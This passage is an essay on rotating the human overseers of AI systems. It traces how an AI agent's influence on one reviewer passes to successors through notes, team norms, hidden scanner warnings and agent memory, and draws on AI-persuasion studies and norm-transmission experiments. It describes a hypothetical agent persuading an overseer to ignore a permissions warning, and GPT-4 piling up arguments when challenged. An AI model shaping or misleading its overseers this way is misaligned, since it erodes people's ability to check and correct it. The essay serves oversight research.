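# Continuity versus independence when the human overseers of AI systems are rotated

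## What one overseer passes on to the next

Organisations that use AI systems usually appoint overseers, who review, approve or stop what a system does. An engineer who reads machine-written code before it goes live is one example. Some overseers work with the same system for months or years, and its explanations may begin to shape what they regard as normal or safe. One possible safeguard is to rotate overseers, replacing each one after a set time whether or not anything has gone wrong. Financial auditing already has rotation rules, for a related reason.

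When an overseer is replaced, much of their judgement remains in documents, habits and settings. Inherited influence is an effect of the AI system on one overseer's judgement that reaches the next overseer. A channel is any route by which a successor receives information or influence. The same channels carry the knowledge a successor needs, so closing them all may leave the successor knowing too little to notice a problem, and keeping them all open may pass on the predecessor's mistakes. No published experiment appears to have rotated the overseers of an AI system and measured what their successors took over, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields and from research on AI persuasion.

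### Six channels between an engineer and her successor

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer at a payments company, spends a year approving or rejecting changes to the company's billing code proposed by an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A scanning program checks every change and prints warnings, most of them unimportant. Two kinds come up almost every week. One reports that a connection timed out. In her first month, Ruth correctly traced it to a test server that restarts at night. The other reports that a change gives more users access to a log folder. According to the agent, the release process resets the folder's permissions anyway. That sounded plausible and Ruth was busy, so she never checked. By the end of the year she ignores both warnings and no longer remembers which one she investigated. Then she moves to another team and Daniel takes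 over.

The agent need not have deceived anyone. Its explanation may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been true in March and stopped being true when someone rebuilt the release process in August. Either way, Ruth now believes something she learned from the system whose work she checks, and it feels to her like knowledge from her own experience.

Ruth's written notes are the most obvious thing she passes on. A page about the scanner can save Daniel the days she spent on the timeouts. But if the page also lists the folder warning as harmless, without explaining how she came to think so, he gets the agent's claim under her name. If she had the agent draft the page, he gets the agent's wording without her having assessed it at all.

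In a spoken briefing, the outgoing overseer can mention things people rarely write down, such as which parts of the code worry her and which of the agent's habits she never got used to. Daniel can also ask how she knows the folder warning is harmless, which might expose the gap. But he may just as easily adopt her general confidence in the agent, which is harder to question than any single statement, and nobody keeps a record for a later reviewer to examine.

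When Ruth leaves, her teammates stay, and so do the team's norms and precedents. Nobody on the team holds up a release for a folder warning any more, and the archive contains dozens of approved changes that had one. Norms often preserve lessons from failures that newcomers never saw, which is a good reason to have them. They can also preserve a conclusion long after everyone has forgotten the reasons for it. In laboratory groups, arbitrary norms have survived for a while after the last founding member left. Approving changes without enough scrutiny is a real habit at AI developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an acknowledgement from within the industry that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

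Overseers also pass on their tools. In May, Ruth set the scanner's filter to hide folder warnings. Daniel needs some filter, because the scanner prints hundreds of lines for each change, but he can't disagree with a warning he never sees, as he could with a note. At the largest developers, AI systems do part of the filtering. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to company disclosures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Those 50 have already gone through automated filtering and AI summarisation, and replacing the human reader would not change any of those earlier stages.

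Managers often do not rotate, and their rules form a fifth channel. Ruth's manager, pleased with a year free of incidents, has decided that small changes need only one approval. Standing rules can help Daniel a good deal by giving him the authority to stop a release in his first week and by limiting what the agent may touch, whatever he thinks of the agent. But the one-approval rule rests on Ruth's reports and perhaps on the agent's summaries of its own work. Daniel has to follow it even if a fresh look convinces him that small changes deserve a second reader.

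The sixth channel is the AI system. If the agent keeps a memory of past work, it may be the company's best archive, and can retrieve in seconds the reason a function changed in February. The same memory may record which explanations Ruth accepted, and the agent can cite her approvals when Daniel first objects. Erasing the memory may not end her influence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat human approvals as a sign of success, tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, and further training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper presents the loop as a risk and does not measure it. If the loop operates, Ruth's approvals could help shape the agent Daniel meets, even if that agent has no stored record of her.

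The unchanged model could also give Daniel the same explanation of the folder warning that it gave Ruth. He would then pick up her error directly from the model, and restricting notes or briefings would not prevent it.

### How strongly AI systems move people who question them

The example assumes that an AI system can shift the judgement of a competent person whose job is to doubt it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people of proven persuasive skill, though it did not involve overseers. It reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the position again. The median conversation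 lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The table gives the shift in agreement beyond that of the control group, and how much larger the shift was with AI systems than with each class of human persuader.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|
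| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement after coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, which measured real donations to charity, an AI system raised giving by 21.3 per cent of a £1 bonus, against 6.6 per cent for professional fundraisers.

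The advantage probably comes from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to the debaters' length and pace, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

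This result is uncomfortable for someone in Ruth's position, since an agent can answer any query with more technical reasons than she has time to verify. But it doesn't transfer directly, because the participants were survey volunteers discussing public policy with AI systems that the researchers had instructed to persuade them. Ruth knows she is dealing with a machine, understands the subject, and can test a claim against the code, and nobody has instructed her agent to persuade her.

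The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but it suggests that much of a system's influence on an overseer may fade after the overseer leaves. Ruth, however, talks to the agent every working day until she goes, and this study of single conversations cannot show what such repetition does. Even if the agent's influence on her fades, the sentence she wrote in her notes will remain, and the hidden warning will stay hidden.

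An earlier experiment was closer to a checker's situation because its questions had right answers. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans, some of whom took a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer them. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for each question the software randomly assigned the partner to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Both good quiz takers and successful human persuaders could earn bonuses. Claude steered people more effectively than the paid humans in both directions, raising their scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. The rules forbade participants to look anything up, so they lacked a defence that a working overseer has.

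A revised version of that research, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), adds a second model, DeepSeek v3. It reports that the AI advantage over human persuaders depends on the model and on whether it is arguing for the truth, and that the advantage shrinks with repeated interactions. This counts against the idea that an AI system's influence on a person must grow with exposure. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the AI's lead over human persuaders could shrink while its effect on the listener stays steady or even grows, and a run of short experimental conversations is a poor substitute for a year of shared work. Still, anyone who argues for rotation because influence accumulates has to address this finding, and no study cited here shows such accumulation in overseers.

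Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* summarises a separate study, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, of what happens when professionals push back. In the study, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to justify or clarify a suggestion. GPT-4 typically responded to a first challenge with many more statistics supporting its original conclusion. Under more pressure, it offered apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. When consultants persisted, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

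The commentator Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer at all, in which case holding firm may have been a reasonable defence of a reasonable choice. He also points out that the model dates from 2023. Both objections carry weight, and a log of what GPT-4 wrote is weaker evidence of how far the consultants' own judgement moved. The pattern is still relevant to rotation in a way that the large persuasion experiments are not. A successor is most likely to ask awkward questions in the first weeks, and if the agent responds as GPT-4 did, it will answer Daniel's with more arguments for the explanation that Ruth accepted. The researchers advise people to check outside the chat, so Daniel would do better to look at the folder's permissions on a live server than to ask the agent about them again.

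It is unclear how much of this applies to trained overseers. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, and they disagreed widely about how effective such persuasion would be. The experiments on people that could narrow the disagreement have not been done.

### Fatigue, lost skill and influence

Influence is one reason to replace an overseer, but much of the existing case for rotation rests on others. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they are mainly concerned with two kinds of damage.

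People who must approve an agent's requests all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. People who leave a task to a machine also get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognising when the machine has done it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues review more recent findings, including one that experienced developers came to treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do.

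They therefore recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long or high-stakes supervision among several people, and rotations that move a person between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. None of these requires withholding information from the next overseer. If Ruth is tired, Daniel should have her complete notes and a long conversation with her, and she can return to the post after a rest. If she is out of practice, she needs some months of writing billing code without the agent. Daniel, whose skills are fresh, still benefits from everything she can tell him.

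Even if Daniel is rested and highly skilled, he may still let the folder warning through, because the note, the filter and the team's habits all influence him to do so. Rotation helps against this only if the handover changes too. The company might withhold Ruth's conclusions from him for a time, reset the filter, or require her to mark which beliefs she verified herself. Each measure has a drawback. Withholding information, for example, lengthens the learning period at the start of every rotation, when a successor performs worse for lack of context.

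An organisation may find it hard to tell which of the three problems it has. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and watching whether the overseer catches them. But if Ruth missed a planted change to the folder's permissions, the test wouldn't show whether she was exhausted, had forgotten how permissions work, or had understood the change and believed it was harmless. They also suggest tracking review times, since approvals that get faster as the work gets more complex are a sign of waning attention. That measure would miss an overseer who reads slowly and carefully but has held a mistaken belief for months.

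This position paper assembles findings from several fields and does not include a trial of rotation. One of its arguments also applies to influence. Scheduled measures such as breaks and rotations do not rely on an overseer's judgement when they take effect, so they continue to work as that judgement declines. Ruth cannot report that the agent has misled her about the folder, because she does not know it has, but a rotation date set a year earlier takes effect whether or not she notices.

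### Does influence pass from person to person?

Writers on AI persuasion disagree about whether an overseer can pass on an AI system's influence. One informal proposal for protecting a company's staff from highly persuasive AI assumes that someone persuaded by an AI system does not thereby gain the power to persuade others in the same way. It allows an exception for information that the persuaded person feels a strong urge to share. On that assumption, a developer can confine contact with a new model to a few designated people, deny them any other important access, and treat the rest of the staff as largely out of the model's reach.

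*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a risk that the proposal leaves out: manipulation spread over many interactions could gradually shift the culture of a team or a whole organisation. The paper supports this with a hypothetical scenario but offers no measurements.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two things that might spread. One is the ability to persuade, and the proposal's assumption about that looks sound. The debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues spent eight hours studying the AI system that had beaten them and became at most slightly more persuasive. They could not type as fast as it could or supply as many claims. A year with the agent should therefore not be expected to make Ruth able to argue as it does.

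The other is the conclusion itself, which can spread without skilled persuasion. Daniel reads that the folder warning is harmless, and he has forty other items to get through and no reason to doubt a respected colleague. The persuaders and listeners in the experiments were strangers, and the researchers caution that messages between people who already have a relationship can be unusually effective. A predecessor giving a handover has that kind of relationship with a successor. A muted warning or a standing rule takes effect whether or not Daniel agrees.

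So the proposal can be right about persuasive ability and still give little protection against inherited influence, particularly where the person who dealt with the AI system later writes the instructions for everyone else. A fairly simple experiment could test how often overseers pass on conclusions this way. Researchers could plant a real fault, let an AI system persuade a first group of reviewers that it is harmless, and then replace them all. Half of the successors would make an informed review, using their predecessors' notes and conclusions. The other half would make a cold review, using only the raw logs, which are the original, unsummarised records of what the system did and produced. If the first half missed the fault more often, the difference would measure the influence passed on through the notes. The researchers would also need to plant some faults that only a reader of the notes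 could be expected to recognise, because otherwise the experiment would measure the harm notes do but not their benefits.

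## Laboratory groups whose members are replaced one at a time

Social psychologists have run a simpler version of that experiment, without any AI system, since 1961. They give a small group a habit or belief, replace its members one by one, and record how long it lasts among people who never met the members who started it. A team that changes this way is a staggered cohort, in which some members always stay while others leave, unlike a whole-team replacement, in which everyone leaves together. The experiments are most relevant to the team norms that Daniel found when he took over from Ruth.

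### A still light in a dark room

The best-known of these experiments rely on the autokinetic effect. A person who looks at a small, motionless point of light in a completely dark room usually sees it appear to move, because nothing else is visible to judge its position against. People still see the movement when they know the light is fixed, but it stops if several other objects become visible. Astronomers noticed the effect before psychologists did. Alexander von Humboldt watched stars wander from a mountain in Tenerife and believed that the movement was real.

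In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif studied how people judge without an outside standard. He used the autokinetic effect, in which a stationary point of light seems to move in the dark. Students sat five metres from a pinhole of light and each estimated 100 times how many inches it had moved. Those who worked alone each settled into a personal range, and their median estimates ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches. When two or three students called out their estimates in the same room, their answers converged. Students who had started in a group kept roughly to the group's figure when they judged alone on a later day.

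The light is useful for studying norms because it never moves. No estimate of its movement can be correct, so any agreement must come from the people in the room. A group that nobody has tampered with also gives the experimenter a baseline, called the natural norm. If a later group's estimates are well above that baseline, someone has influenced its members to give higher ones.

Sherif also varied whether people judged alone before or after joining the group, which matters for a successor like Daniel. The group influenced people less if they had judged alone first. Four pairs who began separately started between 2 and 7 inches apart, and by their third session together they were still 0.34 to 0.77 inches apart. Pairs who had judged together from the start were within 0.20 inches of each other by their third session. Judging alone first still had an effect, but most of the initial gap had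 closed. A successor who reviews some of the agent's work before meeting the team should therefore write down his views first, because they may soon shift toward the team's.

### How long a planted norm lasted

Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture*, added turnover to Sherif's design. They placed collaborators, or plants, among the participants to give exaggerated estimates. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, describe one version, in which two plants sat with one ordinary participant and answered first. After each person had made thirty estimates, a new participant replaced one plant, and after thirty more, another replaced the second. The replacements continued for ten rounds, which researchers in this field call generations.

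In the version with the most plants, three of them sat with one participant and reported movements of 15 to 16 inches (about 40 centimetres), while people left to themselves reported about 4 inches. The exaggeration persisted after the last plant had left, but the estimates eventually returned to the level of the control groups, and adding plants made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell had expected that such strong pressure might create a tradition that would last indefinitely. They attributed the decline to newcomers each answering slightly lower than the people they had learned from, which lowered the norm a little with every replacement.

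Later writers disagree about how fast the planted norm declined. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, say it survived for about four or five generations after the last planted participant left. MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, describe a rapid collapse and attribute it to the norm itself. People's own estimates in such a room normally spread over about seven inches, but the planted participants' estimates all fell within one inch, far above anything the real participants saw. MacNeil and Sherif suspected that a more believable norm would last longer.

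To test this, they seated four male high-school students who were strangers 16 feet from the light at a time. Three of the four were plants at the start. In some groups the plants gave estimates between 9 and 15 inches, centred on 12, and in others between 15 and 21, centred on 18. Both ranges were as wide as the natural one. After every thirty estimates per person, one plant left and a new student came in. Once the plants were gone, the experimenters removed the longest-serving student each time and ran eight more rounds. In groups without plants, the median estimate began at 6 inches and settled at 4.5.

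The table shows the two planted norms over time, starting with the last round that included a plant. Each percentage is the share of the newest member's estimates that still fell within the planted range.

| Round | 9–15 inch norm: median | Newcomer within range | 15–21 inch norm: median | Newcomer within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant left | 12.0 | 95% | 16.5 | 69% |
| 1 without plants | 11.2 | 93% | 16.5 | 55% |
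| 2 | 10.5 | 82% | 12.5 | 23% |
| 3 | 10.2 | 60% | 10.5 | 15% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 70% | 7.7 | 5% |
| 5 | 10.0 | 40% | 7.5 | 1% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 29% | 6.5 | 0% |
| 7 | 8.1 | 38% | 7.0 | 0% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 25% | 6.0 | 0% |

The smaller exaggeration lasted much longer. From the fourth round on, the groups that had learned the larger exaggeration gave lower estimates than the groups that had learned the smaller one. If overseers behave similarly, a slightly wrong belief about an AI agent could distort their judgments more after several rotations than a very wrong one, because each newcomer finds less reason to correct it.

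The data are thin because MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups for each norm. Each percentage for newcomers comes from two teenagers and sixty estimates, so the rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the fourth round is probably due to chance. Their account of why Jacobs and Campbell's norm disappeared sooner is plausible but unproven, because they not only widened the range but also doubled the distance to the light, which changes how far it seems to move. Their own 15–21 inch norm, the closest match to the original, had also mostly gone by the fourth round despite its natural width. How far a norm lies from what people would see for themselves seems to matter at least as much as how much variation it allows.

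### Why an easy rule may outlast a careful one

Approving a change is closer to following a procedure than to estimating a distance. Weick and Gilfillan (1971) studied procedures with a number game, which MacNeil and Sherif describe. The experimenter announced a target, and three players had to reach it by each offering a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, so that the sum matched the target. They could succeed only by following a shared method. At least 25 methods would work, so any one was arbitrary, but some took far more effort than others. The experimenters assigned the first three players either an easy or a difficult method, then replaced one player at a time for eleven generations, telling each newcomer which method the group used.

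By the fourth generation, groups with a difficult method had changed it to something easier, even though the experimenters had explained the difficult method to each new player. Groups with an easy method kept it through all eleven generations, although other methods were just as easy. An organisation that briefs every incoming overseer on a demanding review procedure may still lose the procedure after a few rotations.

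The same finding suggests that convenient norms are the most likely to survive rotation. Requiring only one approval for small changes saves time every day, and so does ignoring the folder warning, so each successor has an immediate reason to keep both norms. Checking folder permissions on a live server takes ten minutes and almost always turns up nothing, so it resembles the difficult method and could disappear as staff turn over. This inference comes from a game in which an easier method did no harm. A lax review rule may do serious harm, but usually too late for the person who adopted it to link the harm to the rule.

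A 2008 experiment with children by Flynn suggests the same. Caldwell and Millen report that children aged three and four will copy even the pointless steps when an adult shows them how to get a reward out of a box. But when Flynn had each child demonstrate the task to the next, in eight chains of five or six children, they soon dropped the pointless steps. This may be because children are less inclined to copy other children than to copy adults. If repetition does remove steps that appear to do nothing, however, it could also remove safety checks, since a check against a rare fault appears to do nothing almost every time.

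Useless habits do persist when nothing exposes them. In *Behavior and illusions*, Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018) had people click on a coloured rectangle while points appeared on the screen at irregular intervals, whether they clicked or not. A person secretly working with the researchers went first and clicked as if clicking earned points. Each participant then watched one predecessor, took over, and was watched by the next. In the two chains where the link between colour and points stayed the same, 11 of the 12 participants copied the first person's pattern, clicking only while the colour that came with points was showing. They also thought they had more control over the points than people who worked alone did. Those who worked alone had three sessions, and their median rating of their control fell from 5 out of 10 after the first session to 0 after the second.

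The experiment had only 38 participants, and the chain members, unlike the lone workers, had someone to copy. But it raises the possibility that rotation helps false beliefs persist. Some false beliefs fade as a person gains experience, and a short term in the job can end before that happens. Overseers who are replaced every few months might pass on a belief that each of them would have dropped after a year.

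### A model of a four-person team

A small calculation shows how much newcomers' behaviour matters. Suppose an AI system has distorted the judgement of three overseers by 100 each, on a scale where 0 means the system has never influenced the person. A fourth person joins and adopts a fraction *w* of the three colleagues' average distortion. After each round, the longest-serving member leaves and another newcomer joins, who adopts the same fraction of the average distortion of the three people present.

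If *w* is 0.9, the first newcomer is at 90. One of the original three then leaves, so the second newcomer joins colleagues at 100, 100 and 90. Their average is 96.7, and nine-tenths of that is 87. The third newcomer joins colleagues at 100, 90 and 87, and is at 83.

| Newcomer | Original members still present | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 90 | 50 |
| Second | 2 | 87 | 42 |
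| Third | 1 | 83 | 32 |
| Fourth | 0 | 78 | 21 |

With *w* at 0.9, the fourth newcomer still carries 78 per cent of the distortion, despite never having worked with anyone the system originally influenced. After that, each newcomer carries about 5 per cent less than the one before, and the thirteenth is the first to fall below 50 per cent. If the team changes one member every six months, the thirteenth joins six years after the first. With *w* at 0.5, the second newcomer is already below 50 per cent, and the distortion later falls by about 28 per cent a round.

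Replacing the whole team without any contact between old and new members gives zero immediately, whatever the value of *w*, because the new members have nobody to copy. Everything useful the old team knew would also be lost.

The numbers are invented, and real newcomers are less regular than this. MacNeil and Sherif's groups had the same structure as the model, with three fixed members leaving one at a time, so the two can be roughly compared. If 4.5 inches counts as no distortion, the groups with the 9–15 inch norm kept 89 per cent of the exaggeration in the first round without plants, 67 per cent in the fourth and 40 per cent in the eighth. The groups with the more extreme norm kept 89, 24 and 11 per cent. No single value of *w* produces either series. Newcomers copied the norm almost completely while a plant remained, and less closely after the last plant left. The plants may have kept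 the norm high simply because they never moved away from it.

The model also assumes that influence runs only from old members to new ones. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2019), a review of methods, points out that when generations overlap, newcomers can influence existing members. A confident newcomer could then correct colleagues as well as resist them, and the distortion would shrink faster than the table suggests.

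### What changes when the source of influence stays

In these experiments the plants always left, but in an office the AI system is still there after the last of the original overseers has gone, and it can give every newcomer the same explanation again. Suppose the system adds 5 points of distortion to each newcomer, on top of what they take from colleagues. With *w* at 0.9, the distortion levels off at 50 instead of dying away, since nine-tenths of 50 plus 5 is 50. With *w* at 0.5, it levels off at 10. Even a completely new team would start at 5. A team whose newcomers copy their colleagues closely can therefore turn a weak but constant influence into a large one. No experiment has measured *w* or the distortion added by the system for AI overseers.

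Other differences between the dark room and the office could make a belief last longer or fade sooner. Sherif's students had no way to find out what the light was doing, whereas Daniel can look at the permissions on the folder. People resist a group more when they can see the truth for themselves. MacNeil and Sherif cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which participants compared the lengths of lines, which people do well alone. Only about 37 per cent of the participants' answers showed any influence from the plants, although the plants agreed unanimously on wrong answers. If overseers can check a belief, it should fade faster than an exaggerated estimate made in the dark.

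Turnover only weakens a mistaken norm if newcomers check the evidence themselves. The norms in the dark room decayed because every newcomer watched the light himself and saw it move less than the others claimed. If Daniel accepts that folder warnings are harmless and never opens one, he has no observation of his own to make him doubt the team's view, and the norm could last longer than any in the laboratory. So a rotation schedule should probably have each newcomer inspect some raw logs.

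The laboratory groups also had little reason to care about their answers. MacNeil and Sherif told participants that the military and the space programme needed the estimates, but wrong answers had no consequences, and the participants were strangers who stayed for only minutes. MacNeil and Sherif thought people would probably hold more firmly to norms that involve their own identity or interests, but left that for later research. Zucker took a step towards testing this in 1977. Mesoudi and Whiten report that when she repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with instructions stressing that participants belonged to an organisation, they passed on the exaggerated norm significantly more faithfully. A company is an organisation in a much stronger sense than instructions can create, which suggests that the original results understate how faithfully workplace norms are passed on.

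Outside the laboratory, a sudden arrival of newcomers has sometimes ended a norm. MacNeil and Sherif describe an old United States Army custom in which enlisted men addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Long-serving soldiers taught it to the first conscripts of the Second World War with some success. After a year of war, when many more conscripts had arrived, hardly anyone but a few veterans still spoke that way. This is an anecdote, and the conscripts had other reasons to drop the custom, including better chances of becoming officers themselves. But it fits the model, in which three distorted colleagues affect one newcomer much more than one distorted colleague would affect three newcomers.

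### Skill passes along the same route

Everything so far supports replacing the whole team at once. The case for replacing members one at a time comes from experiments in which the groups had useful knowledge to pass on.

Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004), in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, had groups of four students solve word puzzles for money. Before each puzzle, the group had to agree on a red card or a blue one. Solving a red puzzle paid each member 10 cents. Solving a blue one paid 25 cents but made the group wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. A puzzle took about a minute, so red earned roughly 10 cents a minute. Blue earned 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute wait, 8.3 with two minutes and 6.3 with three. Every twelve minutes a new student replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

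The groups drifted towards whichever colour paid better, and the size of the difference mattered. With the three-minute pause, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, even though blue offered more money immediately. With the two-minute pause, most groups leaned towards red, but two of them later shifted heavily towards blue. With the one-minute pause, the groups showed only a weak, unsteady preference for blue. So a group can find the better practice and keep it despite turnover, provided that its members can see the results soon enough. Overseers often can't, because a fault they approve may cause no visible damage for months.

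The students taught newcomers partly by giving them accurate information and partly by telling them what to choose without saying why. They also passed on false explanations of how the game worked, which the researchers called mythology. Groups with the strongest traditions used more of it. A team can therefore hand down a sound practice with a wrong reason for it. The wrong reason does no harm until conditions change and the practice stops being sound, as may have happened with the habit of ignoring folder warnings.

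Caldwell and Millen found that skill grew in groups that built things, whereas Baum's groups had only to choose between two options. They ran twenty chains of ten people each, replacing the most experienced member at regular intervals. Ten chains built paper aeroplanes to fly as far as possible, and ten built towers of spaghetti and modelling clay. People late in a chain built taller towers, and planes that flew further, than the people before them. In a further study, the planes improved even when newcomers could see only the finished planes, without watching anyone build or hearing advice. In a third experiment, larger groups did no better, which gives little support to the idea that a staggered team needs many members to keep its skill.

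The paper planes are an encouraging precedent for restricting briefings, since the newcomers learned from the work alone. But a year of an AI agent's raw logs is harder to learn from than a paper plane, which shows nearly everything about how it was made. Teams also develop private shorthand. In *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, Caldwell and Smith (2012) had groups with changing members communicate through drawings. The drawings became simpler with use, until experienced members of one group could not understand those of another. Newcomers picked up their group's signs and used them. If the whole group had been replaced at once, nobody would have been left to teach them. Military units that hand over to complete strangers face the same problem.

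Improvement across generations doesn't prove that replacing people improves skill. Mesoudi and Whiten warn that these experiments lacked a control in which one person worked on the task for as long as the whole chain. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues added one in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024). Their 570 participants combined virtual materials into tools and used the tools to build totem poles. In some chains, four people worked for 25 minutes each, and each inherited a written record of the tools the previous person had discovered. Other participants came back for four 25-minute sessions on separate days and inherited their own record.

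Scores rose along the chains. To measure how much knowledge is lost, and how much time goes into learning, when one person continues another's work, Derex and colleagues compared the chains with the people who came back. They argue that a successor is at a disadvantage on both counts. A record of successful recipes leaves out much of what its author tried without success, and the successor has to spend time studying it. The chains had no overlap, so they are a fair model of one overseer handing a file to the next and leaving. If overseers face the same disadvantages, their learning period will be longer. A staggered cohort could shorten that period, because the newcomer can ask the remaining colleagues what has already failed. Some audit rules phase in the replacement of senior staff in a similar way.

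The newcomer asks those same colleagues about the folder warning. Staggering preserves both knowledge and distortion through the same conversations, and the model above would describe either one. An organisation can try to give knowledge and distortion different values of *w*. A newcomer could spend the first two weeks reviewing a sample of the agent's work alone and file the results, then join the team and learn the rest from its members. Sherif's pairs suggest that the newcomer's opinions would soon drift towards the team's, but the filed results would stay the same, and someone outside the team could compare them with what the team had approved.

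## One-year military tours in Vietnam and Afghanistan

In Vietnam, the United States Army replaced soldiers one at a time inside units that stayed for years, much like a staggered cohort. In Afghanistan, it mostly sent whole units home together and flew in new ones. The Army didn't adopt either policy to protect anyone from influence, but both show what happens to knowledge when people leave on a fixed schedule.

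### A year for soldiers, six months for commanders

Almost every American soldier in Vietnam knew on arrival that he was due to leave twelve months later to the day, or thirteen months later if he was a marine. In *Forging the Sword*, Towell (2004) traces the policy to the Second World War. Army analysts found that infantrymen in North Africa tended to break down after a total of 200 to 240 days in combat, and concluded that the Army should limit each man's exposure.

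The one-year limit seems to have helped. In 1968, psychiatric cases made up 6 per cent of medical evacuations from Vietnam, compared with about 23 per cent from the combat theatres of the Second World War. Psychiatrists also credited less continuous fighting, hot meals in the field and short breaks outside the combat zone, so the limit probably explains only part of the difference. Fairness may also have played a role, since Vietnam had no truly safe rear area and it was hard to justify keeping some men there longer than others.

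Soldiers needed about two months to learn the job and began to avoid risk about two months before leaving. In 1970 an Army staff study concluded that an 18-month tour would have been more efficient.

Officers who commanded companies and battalions usually held those posts for no more than six months before moving to other work. The official reason was the strain of command. Some senior officers hinted that the Army also wanted as many officers as possible to have led troops in combat before any larger war. Few of the commanders recalled feeling burnt out after six months. Many said they had become competent company commanders only a month or two before they had to hand over.

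### Deaths under new and experienced commanders

In January 1968, Pentagon analysts tried to measure how this inexperience affected battle deaths. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints their article with the Army's objections. The analysts sorted battle deaths in 1965 and 1966 by how long each battalion's commander had held his post, and looked separately at larger fights, in which at least one company lost five or more men in a day. In those fights, battalions lost 2.46 men a month under commanders with less than six months' experience and 1.82 under commanders with more. Deaths on other days, mostly from snipers, mines and booby traps, were about as frequent under both groups of commanders.

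The analysts found that officers who went on to serve more than six months had lost soldiers at about the same rate as other commanders in their early months, and that their rate fell later in their tours. This suggests that the Army had not simply kept its best commanders longer.

Company commanders themselves also became safer after the fourth month. The share killed or seriously wounded rose through the first four months of command, then dropped in the fifth to about a third of its peak. But 123 of the 243 company commands in the data ended in less than four months, so the Army kept sending new commanders through the most dangerous months.

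The Army's operations staff replied that an experienced commander might lose fewer men because he had grown cautious and was fighting less hard. Headquarters in Saigon pointed out that nobody had adjusted for the intensity of the fighting, and that the totals of months served differed between tables. The lower death rate was also based on only 50 months of command. Another objection was that whole units were new to the country in 1965, so the troops were inexperienced as well as their commanders. When the analysts used 1966 alone, the gap in the larger fights narrowed to 2.20 against 1.82. Experience probably saved lives, as headquarters accepted in general terms, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

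These battalions had other officers and sergeants who could advise a new commander, but deaths still appear to have been higher under new commanders. Daniel's colleagues on a staggered team can tell him how the billing code works, but if he alone approves the changes, their experience may not fully make up for his lack of it.

### What successors in Afghanistan did not know

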